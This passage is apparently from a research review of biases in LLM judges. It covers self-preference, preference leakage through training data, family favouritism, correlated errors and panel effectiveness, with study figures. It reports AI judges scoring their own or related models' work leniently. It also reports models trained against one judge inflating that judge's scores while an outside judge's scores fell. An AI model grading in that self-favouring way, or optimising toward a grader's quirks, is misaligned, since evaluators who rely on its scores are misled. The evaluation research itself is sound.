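GPT-4 may favour answers that are familiar in more than their wording. When a user asked for a list of "the blue items", GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may reward replies that follow the policies it learned in training, such as stating its limits before answering. Another model could follow the same policy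 in quite different words.

### Making the same mistake twice

A model can also favour its own answers when neither their authorship nor their wording affects its judgement. Suppose a shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent. The coat now costs $96, because the cut takes $24 off $120.

1. Model A assumes that the two changes cancel out, and answers $100.
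2. Model B answers $96.
3. An evaluator asks model A which answer is better, without giving it a reference answer, so model A has to judge the arithmetic itself.
4. It again assumes that the changes cancel out.
5. It picks the answer of $100, which happens to be its own.

Model A would have picked an answer of $100 from any model, but it would probably have rejected $80. Replacing its answer with one that has a different mistake can therefore make Model A look biased towards its own work.

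If this explanation is right, models that are good at a task should also be good at judging it. Across eleven judges, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy at solving problems correlated with accuracy at picking the correct answer, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on knowledge questions and 0.90 in programming. These figures probably overstate the link, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own, and a strong model that always chose its own answer would usually be right.

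Roytburg and colleagues tested this more directly by restricting their substitutes to other models' answers with the same wrong result. Eight of the eleven judges then voted for their own wrong answer no more often than for the substitute, so shared mistakes and general uncertainty are enough to explain their votes. The other three, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, still favoured their own by 8 to 13 percentage points. On the mathematics and knowledge questions the final answers were identical, so the remaining preference must come from the working behind them. Recognition or familiarity may therefore play a part in some of the larger models.

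Shared mistakes might also partly explain why GPT-5 marks its own programs leniently. If it misread a task while writing a program, it may misread the task in the same way while marking, whereas another model's program may fail the same test because of a bug that GPT-5 can detect. This explanation is less useful for tasks such as ranking medical advice, where answers may differ more in emphasis than in correctness.

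### Comparing the explanations

In an appendix to their study of rubrics, Pombal and colleagues used the same data to test several possible causes. They recalculated their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no favouritism, for answers of similar length and for answers of similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then calculated the ratio separately for answers it recognised as its own and those it didn't. The perplexity and recognition tests cover only the nine open models, so they leave out GPT-5, the judge with the largest ratio.

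| Self-preference ratio | IFEval (instructions) | HealthBench (medical) | LiveCodeBench (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of answers | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of answers | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most predictable quarter of answers | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own answers the judge did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

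If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among equally predictable answers. It is close to 1 on IFEval and HealthBench, but most of these nine judges had already shown little self-preference there. On LiveCodeBench it is 1.48, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.61, so some self-preference seems to remain. The comparison is unreliable for less predictable answers, because few of the judges' own answers fall into that group.

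Whether a judge recognises an answer as its own makes a clearer difference. On LiveCodeBench, judges were nearly twice as lenient with programs they recognised as their own as with unrelated models' programs, but stricter than usual with their own programs that they failed to recognise. On HealthBench, judges barely favoured the answers they recognised, and the gap arises because they were harsher on their own answers that they didn't recognise. Pombal and colleagues see these results as consistent with the recognition hypothesis. But a judge might instead say that it wrote a program because the program looks correct, and pass it for the same reason.

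Length had a large effect only on LiveCodeBench. Longer programs are harder to check, and any of the three causes can affect a judge's grade more when the judge cannot check the program properly.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having ten recent models choose from 200 ready-made sentences. Each sentence described an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for one story, and did so 30 times. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

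The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own more than a point higher, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and for how well each model's selections scored overall. They also left out two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero, compared with 0.18 points when those two judges were included. Individual judges still differed widely, and some underrated their own selections.

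In the main experiment, the researchers paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
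|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The true author made no difference, partly because the pairs had nearly equal scores to start with, but that doesn't explain the label effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised the score for answers labelled as their own and lowered it for answers labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for answers labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for answers labelled as someone else's.

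The effect also appeared when the models judged research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

This is better evidence than the earlier label test by Panickssery and colleagues, because the labels here named no model, so no model's reputation could affect the marks. It shows that information about authorship can change a judge's marks, but not that judges work out the authorship for themselves. The unlabelled part of the experiment gave no sign that they did.

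Chae and colleagues also argue that the unlabelled result counts against the familiarity explanation, since each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. This argument is weaker, because they did not measure perplexity and all the selections came from the same 200 sentences. A judge may have found its own selections hardly more predictable than the others.

### Does longer reasoning reduce the bias?

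A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may detect its earlier mistake, so longer reasoning should reduce any self-preference caused by shared mistakes. Three studies have tested this, with different results.

Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict, the same judges reasoning step by step first, and versions that reason at greater length because they were trained further on text by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On the mathematics and knowledge questions, judges preferred their own wrong answer to a correct one less often at each step. However, the extra training may explain part of the last drop, because it changed the model as well as the length of its reasoning.

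Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces a judge's preference for its own wrong answers, after subtracting how often it votes for other models' wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, this excess was larger with reasoning for three of five judges, and went from −3 to 18 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The paper also describes a rise on the knowledge questions. Four of the five judges did vote for their own wrong answers more often there, but the excess fell for all five, for example from 23 to 10 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is rough because the figures with and without reasoning are based on different numbers of cases.

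Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference when they varied the reasoning effort of two commercial models on IFEval. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the other three. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the data do not establish an increase either.

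The disagreement is probably due partly to the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues count every verdict in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, including those caused by mathematical mistakes, which reasoning makes less common. A ratio can stay the same or even rise when a judge makes fewer mistakes, if most of the mistakes it avoids concern other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 84 percent of the IFEval criteria correctly at its default setting and 92 percent at the others, but its ratio also rose. Evaluators therefore have good reason to let a judge reason before its verdict, but not to assume that the remaining errors affect all models equally.

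### What each explanation implies for a remedy

Hiding authorship takes little effort, and the label study gives a strong reason to do it thoroughly. The prompt should also avoid revealing the author indirectly, for example by asking the judge to review "your previous answer". But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges showed self-preference although the medical answers they ranked were anonymous. Removing the name does not remove the cause if a judge recognises its own style or simply likes it.

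Having one model rewrite every answer in a uniform style goes further. It gives the judge fewer clues to authorship and should make the answers more equally predictable. It would not help with shared mistakes, since a polished version of model A's answer still gives the price of the coat as $100. It also would not remove a preference for certain content, such as GPT-4's opening caveat, unless the rewriting deleted the caveat, and then the judge would no longer be marking what the answering model had written.

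Changing the judge removes self-recognition, provided the new judge is not itself under test. A preference for familiar text may remain, because the judges studied by Wataoka and colleagues also favoured predictable replies by other models. A new judge with that preference would favour whichever answering model writes most like it. Changing the judge removes shared mistakes only if the new judge does not make them too. If it also treats the two price changes as cancelling out, it will pass model A's answer just as model A did, and only a reference answer of $96 is likely to correct either judge.

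## How does a judge's preference pass into other models through training data?

Preference leakage can distort a benchmark even when the judge itself is not being tested, because a student model may have been trained on output from the judge or a related model. The experiments by Li and colleagues are still the main evidence for this.

### Three generators and six students

GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. Li and colleagues then trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They started from versions of the small models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses text by other models and could have tied the students to those models too.

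The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, which both use pairwise comparison. Li and colleagues compared two students with the same base model, for example the Mistral trained on GPT-4o's output and the Mistral trained on Gemini's, and had both generators judge the same pairs of answers. If GPT-4o's student wrote better answers, both judges should prefer it. Li and colleagues count a difference between the judges in favour of their own students as leakage.

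They summarise it in a *preference leakage score*. For each student, they take its win rate from its own generator and its win rate from the other generator, and calculate:

average = (win rate from own generator + win rate from other generator) ÷ 2

excess = (win rate from own generator − average) ÷ average

The score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose judges A and B, which taught students A and B, give these win rates:

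| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60% | 45% |
| Student B | 40% | 55% |

Student A's average is 52.5 percent, so its excess is 7.5/52.5, or 14.3 percent. Student B's average is 47.5 percent, so its excess is 7.5/47.5, or 15.8 percent. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two, about 15 percent.

When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score is roughly how many percentage points a student's win rate changes when the judge changes. Here it changes by 15 points, enough to reverse the winner. The winner also depended on the judge for the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0, where each judge preferred the student it had taught. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1 percent of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent, for a score of 18.4 percent.

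Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth model in a further experiment. The table shows the average score across the two benchmarks.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
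| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The leakage is large in four of the six pairs, and Gemini is in three of those four. The score does not show which judge in a pair is responsible, so the researchers had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to these human choices, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

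A score near zero means that the two judges agreed on average. It doesn't show that they were fair, because they would also agree if both favoured the same student, as GPT-4o and Llama may have done. If GPT-4o favoured its own student and Llama favoured neither, the score should have been clearly positive.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. On Arena-Hard, the scores for the Gemini and GPT-4o pair and the Gemini and Llama pair were significantly above zero for both base models, and three repetitions with the Mistral students gave similar results. But when the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7 to 38.7 percent. With Chinese training data and questions, the average score was 32.1 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for the same base model in English.

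### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

To find out how much the kind of tie matters, Li and colleagues varied the experiment with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Tie between the judge and the student | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training text | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the training text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote the training text | 8.9% |
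| A model from the judge's family but another series wrote it | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose the better of two training answers | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

Li and colleagues call the relationship in the second row inheritance. They trained a Mistral model on GPT-4o's text, used it to write training text for a second Mistral model, and had GPT-4o judge the second model. Nearly all of the leakage remained, even when the first model answered prompts that were not in its own training data. A developer who trains on text from a small open model could therefore import the preferences of a large commercial model without ever using the commercial model.

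The family cases used the same generators but different judges, first GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop to 2.8 percent may overstate how quickly the preference fades between model generations, because the older models were also weaker judges, and inconsistent verdicts pull win rates towards 50 percent and the score towards zero.

The last two rows concern how the student learned. In the main experiment, it learned to reproduce the generator's answers through supervised fine-tuning. With direct preference optimisation, the student first learned from text written by people, and the generator then only picked the better of two answers. This reduced leakage from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. When the student saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt, without being trained on them, there was no leakage. Leakage therefore seems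 to depend more on the generator's wording than on which answers it prefers.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) supports this with an easily visible example of style, a teacher model that wrote its reasoning in Spanish. Students trained on the teacher's text adopted the Spanish. In the one set-up that avoided this, the student wrote the training text itself, and the training objective gave little weight to words that only the teacher favoured.

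Developers usually mix text from several sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 answers with text written by people or by various other models, so that the generator's share was 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent. The score rose with the share, and they found no threshold below which leakage was clearly absent.

Leakage also depends on the question. It was lowest in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher in writing and programming. It was also lower when the judge's explanation dealt with completeness than when it dealt with fairness. Benchmarks with definite answers therefore have some protection, though GPT-4o, one of the judges under study, assigned the categories.

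### What the judge responds to

One possible explanation is that the judge recognises answers from a model trained on its output, as some judges seem to recognise their own text. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether such a model had written an answer and, in a second test, which of two answers came from one. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 41 percent of the time on single answers and 52 percent on pairs, Gemini 53 and 44 percent, and Llama 42 and 30 percent.

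The researchers conclude that judges cannot recognise their students. But Llama's 30 percent is lower than guessing would produce, which suggests that it could tell the answers apart but attributed them to the wrong model. The question was also odd, because a model has no record of which other models learned from its text. Failing to answer it doesn't rule out that the text is familiar to the judge.

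The students' answers did contain clear traces of the generator that had taught each student. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to identify that generator from an answer. It picked the correct one of the three 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

To find out which traces influence the judge, Li and colleagues instructed another model, Qwen-3-8B, to rewrite the students' answers, changing one feature each time and keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as judge because Google had withdrawn the older model.

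| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style changed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format changed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Changing the style or format roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, and lowered it by about a fifth for Llama and Gemini. This is good evidence that judges respond partly to surface features, but weaker evidence about which ones, because a model that rewrites an answer's style will also change some of its words and layout. The experiment had no control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without targeting any feature, so some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself.

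These results fit the idea that judges favour familiar text, since a student imitates its generator's choice of words and its answers should therefore be predictable to the generator. Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity, however, so they cannot say whether predictability explains the leakage. Some of the leakage may also come from content, because a student can learn from GPT-4o which points to include in an answer. Changing the answer's style would not remove that part.

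### Attempts to correct the judge

Li and colleagues tested five remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge model. They measured *error bias*, which is how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. If GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer in 30 of 100 cases and wrongly rejected it in 12 of 100, the error bias would be 18 points. A judge that makes many mistakes still has an error bias of zero if it errs equally often in both directions.

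| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One general correction, estimated from separate examples | 20.7 |
| A correction for each kind of case, estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It needs a held-out set of human-labeled comparisons to estimate how far the judge leans in similar cases. A single correction for all cases made matters slightly worse, probably because the bias varies between kinds of question. Paraphrasing did not help either, although rewriting had lowered the leakage score in the other experiment.

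The paper is unclear about what this test measured. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as the open models Vicuna and Alpaca. An appendix describes pairs in which GPT-4's own answer was compared with a student's. If the test used the pairs described in the appendix, the error bias would largely reflect GPT-4's preference for itself, and the results for the remedies would be weaker evidence about preference leakage.

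### How far the result reaches

The students in these experiments were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across three model families, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini ranged from 23 to 35 percent and tended to be a few points lower for the larger students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly repeated surface features, such as format. The decline is slight, and there is no sign in the data that leakage ends at 14 billion parameters, but the leading models are much larger and learn from far more varied text.

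The judges date from 2024, and there is little evidence from newer ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* includes an indirect test. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching scenarios with feedback, and the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of them. If Claude's preferences had passed into the trained models, a Claude judge should have become more generous to them than other judges as the number of examples grew. No such trend met the study's criterion.

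That result is weak evidence against leakage. Every student learned only from Claude's text, so there was no student of another generator for comparison. If 1,000 examples were enough to teach Claude's style, more would have changed little. The judges also marked each answer separately on simple scales, which probably allows less favouritism than the pairwise comparisons of Li and colleagues.

Li and colleagues looked for an effect on a real leaderboard by comparing AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. Among the 41 models on both lists, three versions of Vicuna, which learned from text by OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues describe the impact of leakage as substantial, but the three Vicuna models gained four places in total, and a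 model can gain a place for other reasons, such as the different questions on the two leaderboards.

A larger comparison is difficult because few developers say whose text they trained on, though it may be possible to work this out from a model's answers. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word with its part-of-speech tag and counted recurring sequences of three to five tags, such as determiner-adjective-noun. They then checked whether a model's sequences were unusually close to those of one candidate teacher.

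In a test on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve, although ten had since been trained further without any new text by DeepSeek-R1. It also correctly found that two base models not yet trained on DeepSeek-R1's text were not its students.

Traces of a generator can therefore survive the later training stages that most released models go through. Jang and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeek-R1, as a judge, would give these models higher marks, and sentence structure may matter little to a judge. Their method also works only if the candidates include the real teacher, and it may fail to separate successive versions of the same model. An evaluator could still use it to decide which judges to avoid.

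### When the judge is the student

A judge can also pick up another model's preference through its own training data. Companies and universities often train small open models as cheap judges on verdicts and explanations written by a large model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral-7B as a judge twice, once on verdicts by GPT-4 and once on verdicts by GPT-3.5. They tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad answer and another model had written the better one.

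On one of two training sets, the judge taught by GPT-4 picked the better answer 18 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the one taught by GPT-3.5. On the other set, the figures were 25 and 31 percent. The judge taught by GPT-4 was more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so poor training doesn't explain its lower scores. The gap remained when the researchers kept only training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed, so the written explanations must have passed on some of the preference.

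GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers, so the test can't show whether the judges favored GPT-4's answers in particular or polished wrong answers in general. Both judges did far worse than guessing, which suggests they shared a weakness for polished wrong answers. Even so, the experiment by Liu and colleagues gives evaluators a reason to check how a judge was trained, because a judge built on a Mistral model appears independent of OpenAI but may have learned its standards from GPT-4.

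### Separate judges for training and testing

A judge can influence a model without writing any of its training text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to produce whatever that judge favors. If the same judge also grades the final test, its scores will show progress that other graders may not find. This inflates scores in a similar way to preference leakage, though it isn't strictly the same thing because the model learns from the judge's scores rather than from text.

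In an extreme case from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models were trained with a small judge that gave no reasoning. Their scores from that judge kept rising, while their scores from a much larger, separate judge fell to a very low level.

The obvious precaution is to use one judge for training and a different one for testing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this strictly to a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. Llama-3.1-8B marked the stories for training, and Yi-1.5-9B, from another developer, marked them for the final test. The researchers never used Yi's marks to adjust settings or choose between versions of the system.

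One ranking model trained on Llama's marks scored 0.577 out of 1 in Yi's test, hardly better than the 0.571 for a random order. Sorting the stories directly by Llama's marks gave 0.689. Nahhas and colleagues conclude that the ranking model had learned peculiarities of Llama's marking that Yi did not share. But they did not report its score with Llama as the final judge, so it may simply have learned badly. They used separate judges for training and testing but did not measure how much inflation this prevents. They also acknowledge that the two judges probably learned from much of the same web text.

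Other studies measured the same improvement with both the training judge and an outside one. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write instructions for everyday tasks, and *Autorubric* (2026) trained one to follow complex requests. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a judge's marks to improve an agent's prompt without changing the model.

| What the researchers improved | Gain according to the training judge | Gain according to outside judges |
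|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, *How2Everything* | 13.2 points | 9.2 (GPT-5), 9.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Qwen3-8B, *How2Everything* | 10.1 points | 8.8 (GPT-5), 8.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Olmo-3-7B, *How2Everything* | 10.6 points | 11.1 (GPT-5), 6.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| One model, *Autorubric* | 0.039 out of 1 | 0.023 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| An agent's prompt, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* | 0.069 | 0.129 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

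In most rows the gain was smaller under the outside judge, typically between three fifths and nine tenths of the original, so most of the improvement also appeared in an unrelated judge's scores. The exceptions show how noisy such comparisons are. The gain in the last row almost doubled, but it was measured on 12 tasks. The drop in *Autorubric* was measured on 81 prompts, and because the models wrote new answers for the second judge, the researchers say they cannot attribute the drop to the change of judge.

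Using different judges for training and testing probably matters less when the judge supplies only part of the training signal. *MIND* (2026), a system for psychiatric consultations, used judges from different families for training and testing, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Most of its reward came from a fixed rule that compared the system's conclusion with a known diagnostic label, so the training judge had little influence.

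A team that trains its own model can enforce this separation because it knows which judge it used. A benchmark's organisers usually don't know this about the models they test, so they rely on rules about vendors. *CoEval*, for example, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model under test and describes this as eliminating self-preference by design. The rule keeps a model from marking its own family, but it would let GPT-4o mark the Mistral model that learned from 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, since OpenAI and Mistral are different vendors.

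## Is a judge from another developer independent enough?

A judge that isn't being tested never grades its own answers, so self-preference isn't a problem. Choosing a judge from a different developer than the tested model also ensures that the two aren't from the same model family, but it avoids an undisclosed training link between them only by chance. It does little to reduce shared mistakes, which are common even between models from rival companies.

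### Relatives of the judge

Some benchmarks stop a model from grading its own answers but let it grade those of other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grade from a judge in the same family can differ from other judges' grades. Judges from four open model families compared answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. The researchers recorded each family's share of wins, counting half a win when a judge called a tie or chose a different winner after the order of the answers was reversed.

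| Family that wrote the answers | Wins according to its own family's judge | Average wins according to the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges show the same favouritism towards their own families when each judge's marks are compared with other judges' marks for the same family. Comparing the marks a single judge gives to different families would have given a different result. The Qwen judge gave Qwen a win rate of 62 percent and the other families an average of 46 percent, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge appeared fair, giving Yi 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent. These figures are misleading because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers higher and Yi's lower.

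Awuni and colleagues still found the effect after controlling for which answer two human graders had preferred, using the 248 pairs where the graders agreed and all four judges' results were available. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, as text from other families. Controlling for this predictability weakened the statistical link between family and preference by 61 percent. That fits the familiarity explanation, although something else could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred.

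The judge's true preference for related models may be larger than the table suggests. In 55 percent of pairs, the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, and those pairs count as draws even if the judge favors related models.

A judge can favour models from its own family nearly as strongly as it favours itself. The ratios that Pombal and colleagues report for LiveCodeBench imply that GPT-5 was about twelve times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test for programs by its sibling GPT-oss-120B as for those by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30 percent of GPT-5's failed tests, so using it to judge GPT-5's programs would have avoided only about a fifth of the mistakes GPT-5 made in its own favour.

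Some model families show little or no preference for their own members. On HealthBench, the two Llama 4 judges graded each other more harshly than they graded unrelated models. *Play Favorites* found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama also has the smallest difference in the table above. Since an evaluator can't know in advance how a new judge will behave, it makes sense to exclude the graded model's whole family from judging.

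### Mistakes shared across developers

Even unrelated models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, most of them through multiple-choice answers published by two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both missed.

On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

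The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written question. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Whatever the cause, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models overlapped most. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points to the overlap, while the overlap rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which lists many variants of the same open models, a shared company and base architecture together added 14 points, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. The Helm result is more worrying for benchmarks, because evaluators want the most accurate models as judges and mostly use them to grade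 other leading models.

Different vendor names also don't guarantee that two models are independent. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 each missed about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Coincidence seems very unlikely, but it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the models share an origin or the leaderboard's records contain an error.

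The researchers used one model's answers as the answer key and marked all the other models against it to find out how shared mistakes affect scores. Suppose the judge, the model that supplies the key, gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. A stronger model gets all 80 right and 10 more. When either model misses a question that the judge also missed, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge 60 percent of the time.

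| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 12 | 6 |
| Score according to the judge | 72 | 86 |

The weaker model gains 12 points and the stronger one loses 4, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. In the real results on Helm, judges likewise inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

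This experiment is harsher than ordinary marking because the judge never read the answers it was marking. A judge with a reference answer has an easier task. If the question is who played the harmonica on a television theme and the reference is "Tommy Morgan", the judge only has to check whether the reply names him, so it hardly matters whether the judge would have known the answer. The inflation Kim and colleagues measured therefore doesn't carry over to benchmarks with a reliable answer key.

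A judge that reads the answer but has no reference falls somewhere in between. It may notice a mistake in the working even if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form. The researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to the judge's, beyond what their accuracies would predict.

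All nine judges gave higher scores to models that answered more like them. Controlling for accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and score, but it stayed between 0.35 and 0.65, and was generally lower for the larger judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen 41 percent. Some of the overall correlation probably comes from such pairs from the same model family. Goel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leaving the judge out of the ranking isn't enough, because a judge can favour any model that resembles it.

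Rubrics don't prevent shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that picks a verdict without writing any reasoning. The judges applied rubrics to texts that people had already marked, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human marks. On the wrong verdicts Jev was most confident in, the other judges repeated its mistake 96 percent of the time, while independent mistakes would have coincided about half the time. The researchers note that on rating scales the human raters may have followed conventions the rubric didn't state. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, two judges from the same family agreed about as much as two from different families.

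### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote each mistake. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the label most of them chose counted as correct.

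For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their mistakes over 1,000 items. It would be 0 if a mistake by one judge revealed nothing about the other, and 1 if both were always wrong on the same items. The average over all pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

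effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the nine judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

With no correlation, the formula would give nine votes, and with a correlation of 1 it would give one. At a correlation of 0.391, adding judges hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however large the panel. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a guide for a majority vote. But the votes also show that the judges tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

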